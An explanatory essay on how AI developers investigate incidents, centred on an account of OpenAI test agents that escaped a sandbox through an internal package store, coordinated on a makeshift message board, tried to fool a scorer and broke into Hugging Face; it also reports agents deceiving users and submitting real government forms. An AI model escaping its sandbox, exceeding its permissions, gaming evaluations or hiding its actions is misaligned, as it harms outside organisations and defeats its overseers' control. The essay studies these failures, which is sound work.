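# Incident investigation and whistleblowing in AI organisations: why quick explanations win over careful diagnosis

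## From anomaly to explanation: how an AI organisation handles unexpected behaviour

Incident investigation means finding out why a system failed or misbehaved so that its operators can prevent it from happening again. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have formal systems for it. Companies that build AI models have borrowed much of their procedure from software engineering, where teams keep someone on call for breakdowns and write reports on the serious ones. Whistleblowing is part of this subject because an investigation begins only when someone speaks up, and that person sometimes finds that everyone else considers the matter settled. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation.

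The process starts with an anomaly, meaning behaviour that a system's builders did not expect and cannot yet explain, whether or not it did harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts one that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model looked for the real form, found it on the State Department's public site and submitted that instead. It did this 20 times in May and August, each time with an unfinished visa application. The department processed none of them.

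The model was working as an agent, an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction. Its behaviour counts as an incident, an event in which a system causes harm or crosses a boundary it should have respected. It is also a small case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. Here the end, filling in the form, was harmless enough, and the problem was the means the model used.

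Official definitions can be narrower. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, which reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights or legal obligations, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". Twenty unprocessed applications would probably count as a hazard, and an organisation that investigated only harms might never ask why they went unprocessed.

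A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a last safeguard. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), an Anthropic model told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip ended up in spam and never reached an officer. Luck seems to have played a larger part in a case that METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reported about itself. A flaw in a researcher's home-made app for running agents silently switched off its login, and an attacker could steal a key to METR's account for public models. Across this and a second incident, some sensitive model output was also within reach, though METR believes the attacker never opened it.

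### How common anomalies are

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that grew out of this work, lists 44 events in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each event for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Twenty-five involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if it had been running.

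Of the 44 cases, 18 come from METR's own tests, and METR picked them after a quick look through more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the documents a developer publishes about a new model), three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The count therefore reflects what was disclosed at least as much as how agents behaved, and it gives no rate. It is a minimum, and METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also makes a broader finding that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

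### The path an anomaly takes

Software companies have a standard process for handling things that go wrong. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a handbook chapter for the engineers who keep the company's services running, sets out the steps in order: problem report, triage, examination, diagnosis, testing, cure and postmortem (a written account of the incident, its causes and its remedies). AI developers follow roughly the same order but involve more kinds of people.

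An AI organisation may first learn of unexpected behaviour from users, from researchers reading transcripts or from automated monitors. In early August 2025, users complained that Claude, Anthropic's model, had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) recounts that the company could not at first tell these complaints from ordinary feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes plans to monitor the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, wherever a model has access to tools.

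An observation becomes a report when somebody records it where others can find it. Google opens a tracked entry for every issue, even one that arrives by email. Many of its teams discourage people from reporting a problem only to a colleague, because the rest of the team cannot see the report and most of the work goes to whoever is well known.

The next step is triage, in which the on-call engineer judges how serious the problem is and which team should handle it. Choosing the team has become difficult at AI companies. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit its categories of safety incident and security incident, and that handling it can require specialists in alignment (the study of whether a model pursues the intended goals by the intended means), safety, security and the later stages of training. When an anomaly could belong to any of four teams, it can easily be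 left without an owner.

Containment means stopping the immediate damage. Security staff revoke credentials, block network routes and shut down the running test, and product leads decide whether to withdraw a release. Under OpenAI's new procedure, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the paged teams cannot prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also writing down who may pause or isolate a system, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart, which suggests these powers were less clear before.

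Diagnosis means establishing why the event happened well enough to predict when it would happen again. Engineers do this work, along with alignment researchers when the model's own conduct is in question. Serious cases also involve people with other duties. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's executives received regular reports, outside lawyers took part in the response, and the security firm CrowdStrike assisted those lawyers as an expert.

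Then the organisation corrects what it has found and closes the case. The public sees this stage as a series of status labels. Entries on Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for that year's Claude problems, go from "Investigating" to "Monitoring" to "Resolved", and the last links to the postmortem. Disclosure of model misbehaviour used to be more haphazard. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that any employee can flag a case for investigation and ask for its publication, and technical staff decide.

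### Containment and diagnosis

Suppose the server behind an online shop slows to a crawl every few days, and the engineer on duty restarts it to get the shop working again. The program has a memory leak, which means it takes up a little more memory with each order and never releases it. Restarting frees the memory but doesn't fix the leak. It may also erase the best evidence, since the contents of the full memory would have shown which part of the program was using it up. An engineer who has found the leak can predict roughly how many orders it will take to bring the shop down again, but one who knows only that restarting works can't.

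The restart can still be the right first step. Google tells its engineers to put "stopping the bleeding" before finding the root cause during a major outage, much as novice pilots learn to fly the aeroplane before they troubleshoot it. The handbook adds that responders can work fast and still save the logs. The danger comes afterwards, when the symptom is gone and there is no longer any pressure to explain it.

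The Claude problems of 2025 followed this pattern. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picks one. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software for one type of chip occasionally dropped the most probable token, at a setting where the model should always choose it. Engineers added a workaround. The following August they traced the fault to some steps of the calculation running at a higher numerical precision than others, which produced conflicting results for which token was most probable. They rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens, which under certain conditions returned completely wrong results. Removing the workaround exposed users to this bug. The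 engineers probably trusted the precision explanation so easily because it was correct, though incomplete.

### Immediate, contributing and underlying causes

The shop's failure has several true explanations. The immediate cause, the last event before the breakdown, was that the server ran out of memory. A busy week of sales and the lack of any alarm on memory use were contributing conditions, which made the failure more likely or harder to catch. The underlying cause was the memory leak in the program or, a step further back, a release process that never runs new code long enough for a leak to show. A bigger server addresses the immediate cause and delays the next failure by a few weeks.

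Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make the same point with the Challenger space shuttle. The immediate cause of the explosion was a rubber seal that failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors already knew of the weakness, so the deeper question was why the organisation missed the risk. For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups. Cognitive errors, such as misreading a request, are the most immediate causes. They arise from system factors (training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions) and contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent encounters). If malicious text on a web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger, the developer can filter inputs better and the company using the agent can block the page, and each could truthfully describe its own fix as the solution.

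Ezell and colleagues describe a chain of causes, whereas Kroll and colleagues reject that model and argue that accidents arise from combinations of factors, sometimes with no single root cause and no failed component. The second account seems closer to what AI developers have encountered. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents exceeded their instructions. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off safety filters, some of its prompts contained configuration errors, and it had no purpose-built monitoring to watch the tests live. An investigator could blame the prompts and be partly right. But in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, and better prompts might not change that tendency. How far back an investigation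 goes depends on its stop rule, the stated or unstated criterion investigators use to decide that they have found the cause.

### Why a model is harder to diagnose than a program

In ordinary software, an engineer with the source code and the logs can often find the faulty line, but a model has no such line because its behaviour comes from training. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers so that rewarded conduct becomes more frequent, and it can reward the wrong conduct. OpenAI describes a training run in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a hole in the set-up and copied the original, and the reward it received strengthened the habit. Explaining such a model's behaviour months later requires searching its training for similar episodes, and the search may be inconclusive. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively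 flattering, the company could only suggest, as Ezell and colleagues note, that several changes which looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem in combination.

Google says a good problem report states the expected behaviour, the actual behaviour and, if possible, how to reproduce the problem. For an AI model, even the expected behaviour is hard to state. Nobody can write a full specification for a system that people will ask to do almost anything, and any specification covers only the conditions its writers foresaw. OpenAI notes that users often want a capable agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to distinguish a clever solution from a cheat in training. Two competent engineers can read the same transcript and disagree about whether it contains an anomaly.

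Unexpected behaviour is also hard to reproduce. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs from the same prompt can differ, and faults in the surrounding software add further variation. During the 2025 investigation, Anthropic found that the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and that the bug changed depending on whether debugging tools were on. The company had similar trouble the next spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding tool to three separate changes. Each affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like one vague decline. Internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems. One bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing, and two unrelated experiments then helped to hide it from the investigators. Confirming its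 cause took more than a week, even though the fault was in ordinary code around the model.

The amount of evidence also makes investigation difficult. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs after the Hugging Face incident and initially found three in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. In OpenAI's case, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and outside researchers had six days on the premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). No person can read all that, so investigators use other models to search it and mostly find what they thought to search for. When customers are involved, investigators can instead have access to too little evidence. Anthropic's privacy rules, for example, kept its engineers from opening many of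 the conversations they needed.

A model's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, including the conditions of a test. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during one security test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its consumer product. This drop is good for customers, but it can mislead investigators, because a rerun under slightly different conditions may come out clean while the tendency remains. A model may also behave differently if it detects signs that it is being examined.

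According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks a proper inquiry into a model's misbehaviour should establish whether particular training runs reinforced it, whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the planned remedy would reliably address the cause. Investigators would need to run the models involved, search the training data and perhaps retrain without parts of it to see what changes. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, though a narrower first one could establish basic facts sooner.

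OpenAI's responders have half an hour to decide whether to pause. Long before a full inquiry could report, an engineer will want to resume the test, a manager will want to keep the release date, and an executive will have to explain to someone outside what happened. A plausible explanation on the first day helps all three. If it is wrong, much of the harm may fall on people who had no part in choosing it, such as the users who, eight months later, encountered the bug behind Anthropic's workaround, or a company whose servers an agent enters next time. It is therefore useful to ask of any investigation who benefits from an early answer and who would be harmed if it were wrong.

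## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: warnings that were seen and closed

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To see the models' full ability, the company had switched off the safeguards it builds into its products. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. Agents in the sandbox could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and an internal-only research model, which did most of the damage.

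The agents got out by exploiting flaws in shared software, using credentials other people had left exposed online, and passing discoveries to one another. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and 700 of them joined the attack. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems.

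According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its staff had come across the agents' misconduct at least three times before the break-in: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The tests continued each time.

### Late May: notes in the package store

The incident began with tasks that agents could not complete as intended. On 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but wrote a file there in the process. Four days later another agent, which was missing a data file, left a note in the same place that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet.

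Around that date an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents on the internet when the rules forbade it. OpenAI has not said which team this was, how its members interpreted what they saw or what they did about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, takes the disclosure to mean that staff decided not to interfere, halt work or tell anyone higher up. OpenAI's wording doesn't establish that they decided this. The leaders who handled the July compromise did not know about the board, so word evidently didn't travel far, but staff may have let the matter drop without making a decision.

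Nobody seems to have asked why agents kept trying to reach the internet. Most of the answer was in that first note, since the task was missing a file it needed. Anyone who followed this up would have found the broken tasks, which OpenAI says it tries to fix during training.

Meanwhile, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) records that OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, with access to Artifactory and to the messages that earlier agents had left. This was apparently the research model that later led the attack. OpenAI confirms that the model trained while both the message board and the route to the internet were open, and that its cheating and its more serious unauthorised communication increased during training. The silence in May therefore left a hole unrepaired for six weeks and let a new model learn in an environment where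 forbidden methods worked.

### 27 June: an alert with an explanation

On 27 June a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious traffic inside its research network. Responders traced the traffic to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

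OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but a plausible one is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, and such tests produce traffic that looks like hacking. Once the responders knew where the traffic came from, they had an explanation that was true and made the alert look harmless. That explanation covered who was responsible, but not why agents with separate tasks were communicating or whether the test was meant to involve a service that other work depended on.

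They also seem to have missed that, the evening before, agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory and created their own accounts. OpenAI first mentions finding such an account on 5 July, so the agents kept their control for another eight days. Checking Artifactory's user list on 27 June would probably have revealed the accounts.

### The outage, the repair and the restart

Late on 4 July 2026, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and the service went down. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day. WIRED points out that the company doesn't explain the delay. It may simply be due to the date, since 4 July was a Saturday and a public holiday in the United States.

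This time the responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level takeover. Their security work was quick and mostly good. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. About five and a half hours after opening a security incident, they had a rebuilt Artifactory running with the known route blocked. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Three attempts that day to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, so the repair appeared to hold. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

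OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the rebuild also cleared the message board. The leaders of the response did not know the board had existed. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, confirmed this on X in August and added, "Investigative thesis of that day is wildly different from what we know now". OpenAI has not published that thesis. The company revoked the agents' credentials, so the responders probably understood that the agents were involved and treated the takeover as a flaw in Artifactory that the agents had happened to find.

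If so, they fixed the flaw but not the agents' behaviour. The research model had taken part in the June takeover, and OpenAI put it back on the same test, which included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had solved. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. By the end of the day they had built a new message board.

### From the restart to the disclosure

OpenAI used automated monitors to read the chain of thought in many of its training runs, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In its account, OpenAI mentions no staff response to the agents' activity between the restart on 7 July and 17 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and continued until 13 July. They went from a single server process to administrative control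 across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. It closed the way in, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous system of agents and more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not know which model was behind the attack. It, too, had closed a route without learning the cause, but it could hardly have done more, because only the operator of the agents could find out why they had attacked.

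OpenAI first reacted to the notice as a customer, asking Hugging Face on 17 July whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody appears to have asked whether the agents that had taken over Artifactory two weeks earlier might be the intruders.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to the source of the Hugging Face attack came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and gained wide control over a research cluster. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because its attacker had used them. According to Willison, this is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging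 Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

The response turned from the routes to the model only after this. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the known workloads of the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

### Why closing routes was not enough

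The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that models had escaped from sandboxes before. The employee said the company always tried to patch the holes, but that nobody could patch everything a creative AI might do. David Robinson led work on safety transparency at OpenAI until he left in the autumn. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thinks the company fixes problems only once they emerge, which makes failures all but certain.

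The patches were necessary for containment, but they gave no basis for predicting whether agents would search for another way out. That depends on what causes them to search, and OpenAI did not publish a full explanation until 26 August.

It named four patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, though these made up only 22% of the test. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. These findings suggest remedies beyond repairing Artifactory, such as training agents to stop and report when a task is broken. An engineer who had known these findings on 6 July could also have predicted which tasks were likely to cause the next breakout.

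The problem continued even after the August diagnosis. In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had broken through new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found other unauthorised access that nobody had detected at the time. The company paused training of its most advanced models. It had already paused some training after the July incident and kept its largest planned run on hold. The early-July repairs, by comparison, had interrupted the cybersecurity tests for two or three days.

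### The employees who had asked for more monitoring

Employees had also warned OpenAI's top executives directly, at an earlier point. In September 2026 The New York Times, in an article that DT Next republished, described emails in which two employees told the executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no additional security measures followed. The Times also reported that workers had raised concerns about testing for months, and that managers brushed their questions aside or acted too slowly.

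Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, responded that the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He conceded that OpenAI needed to improve its security faster and said it had slowed some AI development. He did not dispute the exchange of emails in his published remarks.

The reporters saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than recollection alone. However, the employees are anonymous, the article dates the emails only to "months before" the incident, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. The emails show that executives knew of a specific gap and gave the schedule as the reason for going ahead. OpenAI later listed the missing monitors among the factors behind the incident. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, concludes that the company should replace its management.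 The emails don't settle that, since they don't show how likely the executives thought a serious accident was.

The executives' answer may also help explain the advice of 27 June. An on-call engineer who stops an evaluation delays whatever depends on its results, and leadership had already told people who asked for more caution that the tests came first. There is no evidence that the engineers on duty knew of the emails, but they may have learned the same priorities from their everyday work.

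Outsiders sometimes met resistance too. When researchers at the security firm Hacktron showed in July that they could break into OpenAI's systems, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

### How the public account grew

In its first post on the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that its models had broken out of a test to obtain the solutions, and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but the post did not mention that staff had also found agents misbehaving in May, June and early July. It also did not mention a message board. However, OpenAI published the post a day after making the connection and called the findings preliminary.

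Three days later, as AI executives demanded more detail, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). Insiders were already giving journalists some of the missing history. Reuters reported that an agent had left notes on how to bypass internal restrictions, apparently for future versions of itself, and that OpenAI did not monitor models under evaluation by default. A spokesperson said the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples when asked. OpenAI's August publications largely confirmed both points, although they describe the notes as messages between agents.

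Hugging Face published a long reconstruction of the attack in late July. Fortune (2026) contrasted its 23 printed pages with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its own post at the same time. OpenAI disclosed the message board on 5 August in a last-minute talk at the Black Hat security conference. Willison's timeline, compiled from the video, includes the notes from May and the repairs in July. It does not mention the team that saw the board in late May or the decision of 27 June. Both appeared in the technical report on 26 August, five weeks after the first disclosure.

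This order is partly natural because reconstructing the work of hundreds of agents from their logs takes weeks, but investigators should need less time to find out what their colleagues saw. The June alert had gone through the on-call staff, who presumably kept a record of it. OpenAI hasn't said when its investigators learned of either episode, so outsiders can't tell whether they found out late or chose to wait for the full report.

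The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In July both companies described the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the test, and OpenAI wrote that the models were after the solutions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's version, which the company inferred from what it could see on its side. By late August OpenAI had found that most of the agents already had the answers. They believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for that reason. METR and the research group Redwood Research independently examined the agents' behaviour and also concluded that the main aim was to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the agents gained nothing from the effort.

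The July explanation, "cheating", was correct but incomplete. A developer who looked no further might have tried to prevent a repeat by hiding the solutions better, which would not have stopped agents that already had them.

### What OpenAI concedes and what it leaves out

OpenAI published a technical report and an accompanying post on 26 August. The report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The post says they "should have", which admits a failure, whereas the report's wording leaves open that everyone acted reasonably. OpenAI also states in the post that weaknesses in how it responded to early warning signs and escalated them contributed to the incident.

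Neither document explains the decisions. The technical report covers the agents' conduct almost hour by hour in places, but it devotes only one sentence to the advice of 27 June. It doesn't say who approved the restart on 7 July or what that person knew. Mowshowitz complains that it contains no reasoning by any OpenAI employee, and Forlini notes that it leaves out the exact prompt the agents received. OpenAI left the question of how it handles alignment incidents to a separate review, which was still under way when the report appeared. When WIRED asked why staff who knew of the message board had not told the security leadership, a spokesperson repeated the sentence about hindsight.

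The outside investigation could not fill this gap, because OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, after all three sightings. Some of the insiders who could fill it no longer work at OpenAI. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, in a disputed case, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

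### Which signals were clear at the time

People who know the outcome tend to overestimate how clear the early signs were, and OpenAI's appeal to hindsight is valid on some points. On 13 May, and again on 26 May, agents used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that anyone noticed this at the time, and the company has found no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected with the later break-in. Although the activity looks like a rehearsal after the events of July, it would be unfair to count it as a warning that someone ignored.

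Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company "missed and failed to act on". Staff saw signs on three occasions, so for those only "failed to act on" is accurate. The team in late May saw agents on the internet against the rules, which was recognisable as a violation without hindsight. The message board was harder to interpret. OpenAI trains its agents to cooperate through an official tool, and a few stray notes in a package store may have looked like clutter.

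The decision of 27 June is the hardest to judge. People familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that they produce more data than staff can easily follow. If responders stopped every hacking test that set off a security alarm, they might never finish one. OpenAI's report doesn't say how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't tell how careless the advice to continue was. But the responders had already investigated the alert and established that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and using a shared service to move through the network, and they still advised letting the run continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would require staff to justify continuing a run rather than stopping it.

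By 5 July, it is much harder to argue that the warnings were clear only in hindsight. Administrator-level control of an internal service is serious by any standard, and OpenAI treated it that way. The response leaders did not know about the connection to the message board, but colleagues had identified the board only eight days earlier. Other relevant facts were also available. ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's own results showed that its models had never solved 198 of them. After the attack, the research organisation Epoch AI concluded that public tests had already shown what such models could do to real software with their safeguards off.

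OpenAI could have delayed the restart without predicting that the agents would target Hugging Face, which nobody could have done on 7 July. It only had to ask why the agents had sought administrator access, and whether they would still be looking for a way out once the service was running again.

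## Who gains when a case is closed: the incentives of investigators, managers and firms

Asking why the agents had sought administrator access would have required a few specialists' time and a longer pause in OpenAI's tests. Whether such work is worth doing depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that an anomaly hides a serious fault, q the chance that more work would find the fault if there is one, L the loss that finding it would avert, and c the cost of the work, including any delay. On average, continuing averts a loss of p × q × L, so it is worthwhile for everyone affected, taken together, when that product exceeds c.

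### What more work is worth, and to whom

Suppose an AI developer has contained an odd incident, and someone proposes investigating for another few weeks at a cost of $1 million. In this invented example, there is a 2% chance of a serious fault that would eventually do $500 million of damage, and the extra work has a 50% chance of finding the fault if it exists. Continuing would save 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 million, or $5 million on average, which is five times what the extra work costs.

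Now suppose that the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, because the rest would fall on other companies and members of the public who could not recover their losses. The work would then save the developer $500,000 on average, half of what it costs. A firm that considers only its own accounts will stop, having correctly calculated that this saves it money. It would have to bear at least a fifth of the damage to break even by continuing.

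The gap is wider for an individual. A manager whose bonus and reputation depend on launching on time would lose, say, $20,000 by holding the launch for the inquiry, and $200,000 in pay and prospects if a disaster happened later. The inquiry has a 1% chance (p × q) of sparing her that later loss, so it is worth $2,000 to her, and she closes the case. The $2,000 figure assumes that people would trace the disaster back to her decision, but she may well have changed jobs by then. If her superiors might retaliate for the delay, she stands to lose even more by holding the launch.

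| Who decides | Loss at stake | Cost of continuing | Average saving at p = 2% | Lowest p at which continuing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected, taken together | $500 million | $1 million | $5 million | 0.4% |
| A firm that bears a tenth of the loss | $50 million | $1 million | $500,000 | 4% |
| A manager with a launch target | $200,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 20% |

The firm needs a suspicion ten times as strong as the public interest would require, and the manager needs one fifty times as strong. This can happen even when both are honest and careful.

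Nobody knows p. If it were 0.2% instead of 2%, the average saving would drop to $500,000 and stopping would be right for everyone. Data can't settle which figure is correct for events this rare, and the guess often comes from people who have a launch to make. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, as saying that what counts as a reasonable view there depends partly on "the incentives that the people are under". Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI and was talking about the race to build human-level AI, but similar incentives could easily lead people to lower an estimate from 2% to 0.2% without anyone noticing.

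The Hugging Face incident gives a rough idea of how losses are divided. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on how its products worked. Hugging Face had to find the intruder, replace credentials and reconstruct the attack. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power for cyber defence work, though that figure doesn't measure the damage. OpenAI also lost time. In late August, Axios reported that it was still pausing some model work and had delayed its upcoming Astra model. The developer's share of the losses may therefore be well above a tenth once an incident becomes public. But before that, a manager has to weigh a delay that is certain against a scandal that will probably never happen.

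A firm may neglect safety even when it stands to lose a great deal. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led the aircraft maker Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although it worked differently in the new aircraft in ways that pilots did not know about. After a series of fatal accidents, the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. Boeing bore much of the resulting loss, but the prospect of it had not deterred the people who made the decisions.

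### Paying for speed when nobody can measure diagnosis

An employer might try to correct the manager's incentives by rewarding good incident work, but it has to measure that work first. Tracking software already records time to resolution, the interval between opening a case and closing it. The quality of a diagnosis is harder to measure because it becomes clear only later, if at all, when the fault does or doesn't return.

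Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled what happens when a worker has some tasks that are measured and others that are not. They begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever was on the test. In the model, a worker has limited attention to divide between tasks. When one task earns a bonus, each hour spent on another task means forgoing some of that bonus, so the worker shifts attention to the measured task even if they are as conscientious as before.

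In the model, the best bonus for the measured task depends on B1 − d × B2, where B1 is what an extra hour on that task is worth to the employer, d is the number of hours it takes away from the unmeasured task, and B2 is what each of those hours is worth. The best bonus is smaller if the measurements are noisy and the worker dislikes risk. If an hour of closing cases faster brings the company $1,000 but displaces an hour of diagnosis worth $3,000, the best bonus for speed is negative.

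Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples is close to incident investigation. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finished on time, but can't measure attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that a job done with no such care is worthless, and prove that the best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. The builder is willing to work a certain amount without a bonus and, on fixed pay, will divide the time as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality moves all the builder's effort to finishing on time.

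Real investigators wouldn't react as sharply as the proof predicts, because it treats time spent on careful and hasty work as perfect substitutes and leaves out the satisfaction of getting the answer right. Still, some real pay arrangements fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. Applying this to on-call engineers is a fairly safe inference.

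The effect reverses when work on either task makes the other easier. Saving the logs in the first hour can speed up containment and makes diagnosis easier, so rewarding fast containment is less risky than rewarding fast closing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and use strong incentives only in the first. An AI developer could set its responders a target for containing damage, and give diagnosis to investigators who have fixed pay and no target for closing cases.

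An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. In the example, a bonus for discovered faults would have to be at least $1.8 million to change the mind of the manager with the launch date, because she would collect it only once in a hundred inquiries. It would be much cheaper for the firm to stop counting the weeks of an inquiry against her launch target.

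### Why prevention earns no credit

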